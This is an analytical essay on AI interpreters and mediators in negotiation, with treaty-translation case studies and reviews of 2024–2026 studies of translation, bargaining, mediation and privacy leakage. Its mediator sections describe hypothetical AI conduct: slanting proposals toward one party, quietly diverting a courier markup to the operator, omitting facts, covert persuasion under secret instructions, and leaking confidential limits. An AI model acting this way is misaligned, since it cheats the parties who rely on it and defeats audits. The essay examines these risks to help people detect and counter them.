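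In the first article of the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs ceded "sovereignty". The Māori text uses *kawanatanga*, adapted from the English word "governance". *Meaning of the treaty*, a guide by the Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into Māori claims under the treaty, explains that sovereignty had no direct equivalent in Māori society. Māori knew *kawanatanga* from the New Testament, where it described figures such as Pontius Pilate, and from the governor of New South Wales. The second article guaranteed the chiefs undisturbed possession of their lands and other property in English, but *tino rangatiratanga*, the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, in Māori. On a plain reading, the chiefs gave up less and kept more under the Māori text.

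The Crown's version of the bargain differed from the one most chiefs had accepted. More than 500 chiefs signed the Māori text and only about 40 signed the English one, according to 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024). Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki* records that Williams discussed his translation with James Busby, a British official, before the signing, and that they changed only one word, the one describing the chiefs' confederation.

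In 1865, a member of New Zealand's House of Representatives asked whether the chiefs were bound by what they had signed or by what Hobson had meant them to sign, according to the NZ Herald. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) concludes that the agreement was what the chiefs assented to after hearing Hobson's proposals and assurances. The Tribunal found that Britain intended to acquire sovereignty but did not explain this. Its agents stressed that the Governor would control British subjects and told the chiefs they would keep their independence. Since Britain drafted and explained the treaty, it was responsible for making its intentions clear.

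That finding concerns the British government and leaves open what Williams intended. The historian Ruth Ross argued in 1972 that he deliberately avoided the word *mana*, which would have conveyed the chiefs' full authority. Wyatt (2026), in *One Faith, One Love, One Law*, rejects the charge. She points out that Ross did not speak Māori, whereas Williams had lived among these communities for sixteen years. She adds that Ross ignored Williams's later account, in which he wrote that he had "no doubt" the chiefs understood that they were surrendering the government of the country for ever, while keeping their property and their rights as chiefs. Wyatt also argues that Britain in 1840 wanted the authority to govern and make laws, which is narrower than modern sovereignty and closer to *kawanatanga*. E-Tangata's *Ned Fletcher* describes another defence of the translation. Fletcher studied the men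 who wrote the English text and concluded that both texts sought to protect Māori self-government and so do not conflict.

NZHistory, a government history site, suggests that Henry Williams, who translated the Treaty of Waitangi into Māori, believed Māori would be better off under the British and perhaps chose certain words because the chiefs would accept them. A translator who wants an agreement and has no exact word will favor the option the listener likes best, and may sincerely think it accurate. An AI interpreter rewarded for deals could learn the same preference.

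### Security Council Resolution 242

Negotiators sometimes leave a phrase vague because they could not agree on a precise one, and a translator can upset the compromise by making the phrase clearer. After the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, UN Security Council *Resolution 242* called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English does not specify whether this means all of the territories or only some. The French has "des territoires occupés", and Naharnet's *The Tricky UN Resolution on Middle East Peace* explains that "des" means "of the", which points to all of them. English and French were both working languages of the Council. Israel relies on the English text, while the French text supports those who demand a full withdrawal.

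There is good evidence that the English was vague on purpose. Naharnet reports that the unspecific wording made the unanimous vote possible. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador whose delegation sponsored the text, resisted a Soviet attempt to insert the word "all". He later contributed to a book about the resolution subtitled "A Case Study in Diplomatic Ambiguity", which *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five* lists among its references. However, this evidence is about the English wording and does not establish that whoever wrote the French meant to help the Arab states.

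Comparing the two versions has not ended the argument either. A chapter published by the Jerusalem Center maintains that the resolution does not ask Israel to leave all the territories and recommends negotiating the borders. In *Conceived in Law*, Lynk argues that international law resolves the ambiguity, and he stresses the resolution's statement that acquiring territory by war is inadmissible.

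In the machine sale, the parties might agree on "delivery in the spring" while the buyer hopes for March and the seller plans for May. If the interpreter translates this as "at the start of spring", the buyer hears a promise the seller never made. If the interpreter asks the seller which month they mean, this may reopen a point both sides preferred to leave alone. When the other language forces a choice between meanings, it is probably fairest to tell both parties, but an interpreter built for speed is unlikely to stop to do so.

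### What machine translation does to tone

Historians can compare two texts of a treaty, but Meet's recordings don't allow such a comparison, so most of what we can learn about AI interpreters has to come from experiments. Three relevant experiments from 2026 measure unintended effects, since none used a model that had been told to favour one side.

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested ten AI interpreters in September on 5,624 short scenarios drawn from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each scenario, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist of yes-or-no criteria in three layers: meaning, the speaker's purpose and tone, and social fit, such as the right honorifics. The same model then judged the translations.

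All ten interpreters did best on meaning, worse on tone and worst on social fit. For translations into Korean, the average pass rates were 83%, 67% and 56%. Standard quality scores missed many of the failures. In one case, Google Translate translated an Indonesian line about being unable to change the past into Korean, and a widely used metric placed the result in its top quarter. The translation met only 2 of the 23 criteria on its checklist, mainly because it sounded cold where the line called for warmth. Even with the strongest interpreter, 10% to 12% of the translations that such metrics placed in their top quarter met no more than 60% of the criteria on their checklists.

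Instructions made a large difference. On a harder subset of about 1,090 scenarios, the researchers gave seven models four different briefs:

| Brief given to the interpreter | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Translate literally, with no background | 36.4% |
| Translate literally, with the context of the conversation | 40.3% |
| Follow a specification of purpose, audience and tone | 49.0% |
| Translate liberally, with notes on both cultures | 51.3% |

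Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the most, from 40.3% with the first brief to 75.2% with the last. The last brief instructed the model to convey the intent and impact of a message and to adapt idioms and honorifics, while staying faithful to what the speaker meant. This requires the judgement that Arzik Erzurumlu regards as uniquely human. An operator therefore has good reason to give an interpreter this freedom, but it also makes a slanted rendering easier to defend. A few extra words in the brief, such as a request to keep the client's offers sounding firm, might pass as ordinary guidance on style.

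The study also suggests that a slanted translation would be harder to catch if it changed the politeness of an offer rather than its meaning. The researchers deliberately broke one requirement at a time in some translations and tested whether three judge models noticed. The judges caught between 81% and 90% of these faults, and did worse on social fit, which includes politeness, than on meaning. The faults favoured neither party, so the study did not test slanted translations directly.

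The researchers had difficulty using people instead because they could not find annotators fluent in both languages for all 12 translation directions. Native speakers of the target language rated the translations without seeing the originals, and marked between 8% and 17% of the items as unsure. A buyer who hears only the interpreter's version also cannot compare it with the original, and has more at stake than the annotators did.

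The drop from meaning to social fit may be smaller than the headline results suggest. The human ratings implied that the judge was 12 to 19 points too harsh in three of the four languages, with a larger error on tone and social fit than on meaning. The subtitles also came from scripted drama, and none of the scenarios involved bargaining over a machine.

### Bargaining in different languages

The other two experiments had no interpreter. They kept the bargaining problem the same and changed the language in which AI agents negotiated.

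*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, January 2026) reports on 4,320 games that language models played in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Claude Haiku, all now old. In one type of game, one player proposed how to divide 100 units, and the other could accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Proposers offered 43 units on average in English but 38 in Punjabi. Responders accepted 93% of proposals in English, 87% in Punjabi and 84% in Gujarati. These differences persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions.

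In a second game, similar to the machine sale, a buyer and seller had a surplus of 20 to divide. Sellers gained 7.1 in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages, but the differences were not statistically significant. The language did affect how the agents bargained, with talks taking longer in Punjabi than in English.

A November study with a newer model found larger effects. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle in English and in Korean over 12 items from American classified advertisements. They told some buyers to be cooperative and others to be headstrong, and gave the rest no persona. Some sellers needed cash quickly. The agents reached agreement in 112 of 214 valid runs in English and 167 of 216 in Korean.

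Cooperative buyers nearly always made a deal in either language. Among buyers with no persona, the agreement rate rose from 25% in English to 74% in Korean, and among headstrong buyers it rose from 34% to 60%. Buyers' opening offers barely differed between the languages, but sellers conceded much more in Korean. A separate language model labelled 11.7% of sellers' refusals and counter-offers as softened in Korean, compared with 3.6% in English. The researchers treat those labels as descriptive and do not claim that politeness caused the concessions.

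Agreed prices were also lower in Korean. On a scale from 0 (the buyer's target price) to 1 (the seller's target price), deals averaged 0.51 in English and 0.26 in Korean. If the buyer of the machine hoped to pay 110 and the seller hoped for 130, those averages would mean prices of about 120 and 115. But the two averages cover different sets of deals, since many negotiations that succeeded in Korean failed in English, so the same sale would not necessarily be 5 cheaper in Korean. A repeat with another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, also produced more agreements in Korean (49%, compared with 35% in English), though the margin of error for the difference included zero.

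The two studies differ in their models, languages and instructions, and either result might not apply to a particular product. They still give a company reason to test its delegates in every language it offers. They don't show what happens when a Korean-speaking buyer and an English-speaking seller negotiate through an interpreter, because both agents in the Korean study always used the same language.

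Translation may still have affected the Korean results. Eom and Khandwekar translated the agents' instructions as well as the advertisements, and they acknowledge that an order to be headstrong may be stronger in one language than in the other. If a translation system relays a principal's instructions to a delegate, the principal runs the same risk and could end up with a softer negotiator than they asked for.

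The researchers also corrected 4 of the 12 advertisements, where the translation model had added friendly closing lines that were not in the English, such as an invitation to message the seller. They deleted these because the lines would have made only the Korean advertisements sound warmer. One researcher, who spoke fluent Korean, found the additions by comparing the two versions line by line.

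## How a mediator can steer which deal is reached

A mediator can write the offer, not just change how it sounds, as an interpreter can. Either party can still reject it, so neither has to accept a deal it considers worse than the one it already has. But the right to refuse does not protect a party's share of any value a new deal adds.

### An improvement that favours one side

Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine have agreed on a price of 120, so each gains 20. A mediator then privately asks each what else they care about and learns that fast delivery would cost the seller 5 and is worth 15 to the buyer. Adding fast delivery to the deal would increase their combined surplus from 40 to 50, but the price would also have to rise, or the seller would be worse off than under the original deal.

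With fast delivery at a price of *p*, the seller gains *p* − 105 and the buyer gains 155 − *p*. The seller does better than under the original deal at any price above 125, and the buyer does better at any price below 135. Every price between 125 and 135 is therefore a Pareto improvement, but the extra 10 in total gains can go almost entirely to either side.

| Price with fast delivery | Seller's extra gain | Buyer's extra gain | Product of the extra gains |
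|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 128 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 130 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 132 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 134 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

A mediator that favours the seller can propose 134 and truthfully tell the buyer that the new deal is better for both parties. A buyer who refuses goes back to paying 120 for ordinary delivery and loses the gain of 1 from the new deal. Refusing makes sense only as a protest against an unfair split, but the buyer cannot tell how the gains are split because they do not know what fast delivery costs the seller.

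The mediator could also divert most of the gain to its operator. Suppose the seller has never arranged fast delivery and lets the mediator choose a courier. The mediator picks one that charges 13 instead of 5 and gives the operator the extra 8. At a price of 134, the buyer and seller each gain 21, which is still better than 20, so both accept. The hidden fee could come close to 10 before either party had a reason to refuse.

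### The Nash bargaining solution

Calling 134 slanted assumes some idea of a fair price. The best-known candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would have if they failed to agree. Here they would fall back on the original deal, so the quantity to maximise is

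(*p* − 125)(135 − *p*)

which peaks at *p* = 130, where each party gains an extra 5.

Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It picks a deal that no other available deal could improve on for one party without making another worse off, and it treats parties in identical positions identically. The deal stays the same if one party's gains are measured in different units, or if options the rule would not have chosen are removed.

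An auditor who knew both parties' true valuations could use 130 as a benchmark. However, the rule takes the fallback as given, and the fallback may already be unfair. Suppose the original price was the slanted 128, which gives the seller 28 and the buyer 12. Adding fast delivery then helps both parties at any price between 133 and 143, and the Nash solution is 138. The mediator has split the additional gain of 10 evenly, but the seller ends up with 33 and the buyer with 17. If the mediator had settled price and delivery together, with no sale as the fallback, the same rule would have given a price of 130 and a gain of 25 each. Whoever decides when the mediator enters the negotiation can therefore affect which price counts as fair.

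The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, is an alternative to Nash's rule that gives the parties gains in proportion to the most each could hope for. It also selects 130 in the original example. But if the buyer's company forbids them to pay more than 128, the seller can gain at most 3, while the buyer can still hope to gain 10. Nash's rule then selects 128, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects about 127.3. The difference is small here, but a mediator could defend either price on principle, and so could choose the rule that suits the party it favours.

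### Menus, first numbers, summaries and deadlines

A mediator can offer the buyer fast delivery at 132, 133 or 134 and let them choose, rather than insisting on 134. A buyer who picks 132 gets only 3 of the extra 10, but may defend the deal afterwards because they chose it freely.

The order of the options may matter too. People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they hear, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A figure of 132 looks like a concession if the mediator mentions 134 first, but expensive if it mentions 126 first. It is hard to say how strong this effect would be with an AI mediator, because the mediation experiments described below did not vary the first figure or the order of the options.

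The mediator also decides what each side learns about the other. It might tell the buyer that the seller "would need to be compensated for the faster schedule" without mentioning that 5 would be enough. The buyer will probably assume the seller wants more. The mediator can plausibly cite confidentiality as its reason for omitting the figure, and it can guard one party's secrets more strictly than the other's.

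Language models already omit some views more than others when they summarise. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought they held a minority view. Every model in the study represented people who said they did less well than it represented the others. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that such summaries also depend on the order in which the model reads the opinions. A mediator has far less to summarise, but if it always reads the seller's interview first, any effect of order would always favour the same party.

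A mediator that speaks for a less powerful party may weaken that party's message, even when it relays the message accurately. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI system relayed the junior's message to the others. These juniors took part more, but they felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied, and the group discounted the message as AI-generated. The final decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across groups with and without AI help.

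Finally, a mediator can press for an answer. It might say that a proposal expires tonight, or that most people in the buyer's position accept. Each refusal also reveals something about the buyer's limit. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real Chinese civil disputes, with language models playing every role. They measured acceptance separately from satisfaction, because a party may accept a settlement and still be unhappy with it, and reported a pattern of "surface-level consensus". Simulated disputants are weak evidence about people, but the difference between acceptance and satisfaction matters for any mediation service that advertises its settlement rate.

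### An experiment with 344 negotiators

The two-stage machine sale follows a procedure called post-settlement settlement, which the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985. The parties first make their own deal, and a neutral third party then looks for one that both would prefer. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested a version with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the third party.

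The researchers recruited 344 American adults online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Each participant earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the final agreement was for them. The researchers stressed that partners were not competing for the bonus. In the control group, each pair's agreement was final.

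In the other group, the AI system interviewed each party privately for three minutes after they made a deal. It could read the deal and the negotiation transcript. It could not read the parties' confidential instructions, but participants could paste in anything they liked. A second AI agent read both interviews and wrote a new proposal, which replaced the original deal only if both parties accepted it.

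Both parties accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one party accepted, and in one pair both refused. Participants who had used the system rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control group, a difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). They also rated the agreement 0.71 points fairer and were happier with the process.

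Yang and Nyarko contrast these results with those of earlier software for the same procedure. In a 2016 study of 163 pairs whose first deals had left gains unclaimed, only 21 improved their deals. Those users had to reopen the bargaining themselves, which some people in an older study had found unpleasant. With the new system, the parties only give a three-minute interview and answer yes or no to the proposed deal. This convenience probably explains some of the system's success, but it also means that the parties never bargain over the new gain, so the mediator alone decides how to divide it.

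The experiment hardly tested how fairly the system would do so. The proposed price matched the original one in 73 of the 75 pairs and was lower in the other two. The system mainly added terms the parties had not considered. Seventy proposals specified the timing or method of payment, and 65 covered the practicalities and fees of the transfer. Some of these terms shift money, since somebody has to pay the fee, but the researchers did not score the deals in money or points. They describe the accepted proposals as Pareto improvements because both parties accepted them. Acceptance shows that each party expected to be no worse off, which would also be true of the machine buyer at 134.

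The higher ratings have a similar weakness. A buyer who moves from 120 to 134 with fast delivery is slightly better off and sees no sign of unfairness, so their satisfaction might rise as well. Yang and Nyarko also point out that the control group had no comparable conversation, so some of the improvement may come from the attention itself or from the promise of a "win-win" offer, which participants had read beforehand.

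Raiffa's procedure is meant to make it safe for parties to be honest. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is open, so that the seller can't exploit it, but can reveal it once the price is fixed. This works only if the price stays fixed. In the machine sale, fast delivery requires a new price, and a buyer who admits that speed is worth 15 tells the mediator how much it can charge. The mediator can then reduce the buyer's share of the new gain, although the original gain of 20 remains safe.

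The interviews also show how much depends on what the mediator asks about. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, more than any other term, but only 29 of the 105 people whose view was clear enough to classify wanted it. Assurances about legal ownership came up in 19 interviews, and 16 of the 18 people with a clear view wanted them. The interviewer had instructions to suggest possible terms after an open question, so it may have raised promotion itself. A mediator could shape the proposal before anyone drafted it by asking buyers mainly about things sellers like to sell.

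### AI mediators in angry disputes

A dispute over a past wrong is harder to mediate than a sale. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o always played the buyer, who believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey. Each side had posted a bad review of the other, and they could negotiate over a refund, the two reviews and apologies. Some sellers had no mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had an AI mediator built on GPT-5. Both the human and AI mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue.

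The AI mediator proposed trade-offs at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI intervened, but not after human mediators did. The evidence that the AI produced better deals is weaker. Its advantage in the parties' combined score appeared to grow when their priorities left more room for trade-offs, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Sellers walked away or faced a walkout in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

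The finding about trade-offs matters most for slant, because a mediator that proposes more terms has more chances to favour someone. Hale and Gratch print two of the AI mediator's messages as examples. Both include a full refund if the buyer returns the jersey, with the buyer paying for return shipping. If the seller did send the wrong jersey, many people would expect the seller to pay. Someone has to pay for shipping, and two examples do not establish a bias, but they show how a mediator can settle a small point in one side's favour while the parties argue about a larger one.

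Onlookers tend to like such messages. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 106 people two interventions in the same dispute, one by an AI mediator and one by an untrained person, without saying which was which. Seventy-one thought the AI's was more effective. Professional mediators might have done better, but neither study compared AI systems with them.

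### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator was designed for political disagreement. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to write statements that people with different opinions can endorse. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
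2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs, picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats the process until it has four winners.
5. The members rank those four themselves and write critiques of the one they prefer as a group. The system drafts revised statements, and they vote again.

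*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Some of the same researchers have since suggested that a similar tool could help several parties, including states, negotiate the text of a document.

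The predicted election in steps 3 and 4 accounts for much of the system's quality, but it could also disadvantage a minority. Suppose two members of a group of five prefer statement A and three prefer statement B. One of the three writes in a second language, and the model wrongly predicts that they would choose A. A wins the predicted vote by three to two, and B may never reach the members, who vote only on the finalists. If the model mispredicts some people's choices more often than others', those people will have less influence across repeated discussions.

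Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and that people over 65 were under-represented among the 2,110 participants whose data trained the system. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions about them. In a two-party negotiation, each side could check the predictions about itself without seeing those about the other side.

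Confident or authoritative users might also gain more influence over the consensus. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) raised this concern about an earlier version of the system in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They could not tell exactly why people preferred its statements.

In the 2024 experiments, the Habermas Machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave the minority extra weight. But Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that this holds only on average. The Schulze method, which the system uses to choose the winning statement, lets even a slight majority override everyone else. If the system drafted 99 neutral statements and one that insulted a minority, the insulting statement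 would win if a slight majority preferred it.

They propose giving every group of voters veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters could block a statement if all its members preferred 70% of the alternatives to it. In the machine sale, each party is half of the voters, so each could block any price if it preferred more than half of the alternatives to that price. If the alternatives are spread evenly between 125 and 135, the buyer would block every price above 130 and the seller would block every price below it. Only 130 would remain, which is also the Nash solution.

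This veto is much stronger than an ordinary right to refuse, but it still depends on the list of alternatives. If the mediator generated prices only between 131 and 135, the veto would leave 133. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the voters must find the source of the alternatives broadly acceptable. In a private mediation, the parties may not know what that source is.

Other critics question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises their argument that a system optimised for agreement treats deliberation as a way to manufacture a statement. The statement may hide conflicts of values, and participants cannot tell whose views shaped which phrase. One of these critics, Volpe, adds that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

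Tessler and colleagues offer a partial reply in their 2026 paper. They use "common ground" to mean something that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they personally believe it. It can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They also stress that the system only makes proposals, which participants can criticise, revise or reject.

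The reply shows that such a system could record disagreement, but not that a system trained on people's approval would do so. Tessler and colleagues concede that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce bland statements. The right to reject also has the same weakness as in the machine sale, since people compare a statement with the others they have seen. Bland wording may do further harm when two parties are negotiating. If the mediator replaces "delivery by 1 March" with "prompt delivery" because both sides approve of it, the party that needed the date no longer has it in the agreement.

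### Changing minds and choosing terms

A mediator might also try to change what people believe, for instance by persuading the buyer that fast delivery is worth 20 instead of 15. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how well covert persuasion works in everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and some people in this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

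Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable but about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never encountered the subject. But rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people whom the covert arguments did reach was still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Perhaps a passing remark is less convincing than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than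 the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

Mediation removes some of these obstacles, because the parties have come to discuss the subject on which the mediator is biased and they expect it to argue for its proposals. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it positively or to give a balanced view. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income, and some of the shift remained three weeks later. Still, people may be harder to persuade about their own money than about social media.

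Choosing the terms may matter more than persuasion because it does not require anyone to change their mind. The buyer can still believe, correctly, that fast delivery is worth 15 and sign at 134. A mediator that started from a fair proposal of 130 would have to persuade the buyer to give up 4 of the 5 they stood to gain to do as much damage. A mediator that slants its proposal only has to pick a different number and have both sides accept it, as they did in 87% of the pairs in Yang and Nyarko's experiment.

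That figure and the 1 point from covert persuasion measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which method is stronger. Accepting a useful extra clause is much easier than changing one's politics, and a mediator can combine the two methods by arguing openly for a slanted proposal. Covert persuasion is easier to catch than a slanted proposal. Velez and colleagues point out that it has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could give the chatbot the same prompts over time and look for a change. A proposal of 134 also appears in writing, but it looks like any other price unless the auditor knows what both parties told the mediator in private.

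## How private information leaks or is misused

In the machine sale, the mediator could propose 134 because the buyer had told it what fast delivery was worth. Negotiators usually hide such facts from each other. Yang and Nyarko explain that both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the disclosing party risks being exploited.

A neutral mediator seems to remove that risk, so Yang and Nyarko's system interviewed each party privately. People do speak more freely when sharing information can no longer hurt them. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment on procurement auctions in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. That location also cost the suppliers the least. Recommending it before the auction could drive down the price, while the winner could recommend it afterwards and keep the savings. Suppliers recommended it 42% of the time before the auction and 94%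 of the time afterwards.

A party that confides in a mediator can be harmed in three ways. The mediator may tell the other side the secret, the other side may work it out from the mediator's proposals, or the company that operates the mediator may exploit it.

### Outright disclosure

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how often AI delegates reveal their principal's limit. Seventeen open-weight models each negotiated 1,435 simulated cases, such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. Liu counted a disclosure only if the model presented the figure as a limit, not if it just offered that amount. Disclosure rates ranged from 2% to 80% across the models. Sixteen of the 17 revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal that breached it.

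In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. Her delegate asked for $165, but added that she would file a complaint unless they agreed on a figure "at or above $145". This threat revealed the lowest credit she would accept, and they settled at $145.

Liu scripted the other side to offer exactly the delegate's limit once it learned what that was, and then to hold firm. On a scale from 0 (a deal at the limit) to 1 (the best result a faithful agent could get), a careful rule-based delegate averaged 0.70. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced this to zero. The same sentence lowered the scores of two language models by about 0.3 each, in cases where they reached a deal with and without it and had not already disclosed the limit. These are worst-case figures because, as Liu notes, today's AI negotiators often fail to exploit a limit they know.

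*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* tested several of the leading commercial models, which Liu did not. Nine of its 13 models mostly followed their principal's legitimate requests, and these leaked a secret in 12% of conversations on the main test and 18% on a set of cases written later. The three models that refused too much leaked in 3% of conversations on the main test and 1% on the later set.

Explicit instructions to keep information secret reduced leaks only slightly in *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of negotiations among several agents. GPT-4 leaked 61.4% of private items when it had to judge for itself what was sensitive, and 56.0% when its instructions identified the secrets. GPT-4 is an old model and had the highest leak rates in the test, but the instructions made a similarly small difference to Claude 4.1 Opus. Many of the leaks were partial, but even a partial leak may be enough for a skilled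 opponent.

The software around a model can also leak private information. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment whose code had given agents unintended access to private information. Correcting the code reduced the measured leakage for one model, Llama-3-8B, from 69% to zero. An operator could make the same mistake with a mediator, which would expose the parties' information even if the model never disclosed it.

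These experiments tested delegates and other negotiating agents, so they do not show how often a mediator would leak. A mediator holds both sides' secrets and has to write to both, which gives it more chances to leak them. If it states one side's secret to the other, the sentence stays in the record for an auditor to find, but the side whose secret was leaked may never see that chat.

### What a proposal gives away

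A mediator can reveal a secret without ever stating it. Suppose it always proposes the midpoint of the two reservation values, and the buyer knows this. If the seller's limit is *s* and the buyer's is *b*, the proposal is *P* = (*s* + *b*)/2, so the buyer can calculate *s* = 2*P* − *b*. A buyer whose limit is 140 and who sees a proposal of 120 learns that the seller's floor is

2 × 120 − 140 = 100

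The buyer now has less reason to accept 120. On a service that allows direct offers, as Adri does, the buyer can reject the proposal and offer 105, knowing the seller would still gain 5.

The buyer can learn the seller's limit without revealing their own. If they falsely report a limit of 130, the mediator proposes 115, and 2 × 115 − 130 again gives the seller's limit of 100.

A seller who knows the rule can do the same calculation, so a midpoint rule favours neither side if both understand it. But a company that uses the mediator hundreds of times a year may work out the rule from experience, while a first-time user will not. An operator could also favour a big client by telling it how the mediator chooses its proposals. Every proposal would still be at the midpoint, so an auditor who compared the proposals with the parties' limits would find nothing wrong.

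A language model is unlikely to follow such a simple formula, but any proposal that depends on a secret carries some information about it. A buyer with access to the same model could run the case privately with different invented floors and see which ones lead to a proposal of about 120.

Adding random noise to proposals gives some protection to each party's private limit. Suppose the mediator takes the midpoint between the buyer's ceiling and the seller's floor, then adds or subtracts up to 5 at random. A buyer with a ceiling of 140 who sees a proposal of 120 knows only that the midpoint lies between 115 and 125, which puts the seller's floor between 90 and 110. The protection weakens if the mediator makes many proposals with fresh noise, because the buyer can average them. Noise also makes bias harder to detect, since a proposal of 124 that deliberately favours the seller would look like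 chance.

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) tests a similar remedy for delegates, whose pattern of offers can reveal a secret budget. Randomising the offers made an adversary 43% to 50% less accurate at inferring the secret, and 90.4% of the negotiations still succeeded. The researchers generated all 3,000 negotiations from their own model, so the method might do worse against a real opponent.

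### How parties respond

A seller who fears that the buyer will work out their floor has a reason to misreport it. If they report 115 instead of their true floor of 100, the mediator proposes 127.5 and the buyer calculates a floor of 115. This hides the true floor and raises the price, but the seller risks losing the sale if the buyer's limit is below 115.

Parties have a reason to exaggerate even when nothing leaks, because their reports affect the price. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a game in which each side submits a sealed figure. If the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's, the sale goes ahead at the midpoint between the two.

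Suppose the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. The game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, in which both sides' figures rise in a straight line with their true values:

- The seller names (2/3)*c* + 1/4.
- The buyer names (2/3)*v* + 1/12.

The sale requires (2/3)*v* + 1/12 ≥ (2/3)*c* + 1/4, which simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4. The parties therefore lose every worthwhile sale that would have gained them less than 1/4. These make up 44% of worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible gains, because they are the least valuable.

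In the machine sale, suppose each side's limit could be anywhere from 80 to 160, so a quarter of the range is 20. The seller, whose limit is 100, names about 113, and the buyer, whose limit is 140, names about 127. The price is still 120. If the seller's limit were 125, the seller would name 130 and the sale would fail, even though it would have left the parties a combined 15 better off.

Exaggerating does not keep the limits secret here. When a sale goes ahead, a buyer who knows the seller's strategy can work out from the exaggerated limit of 113 that the true limit is 100.

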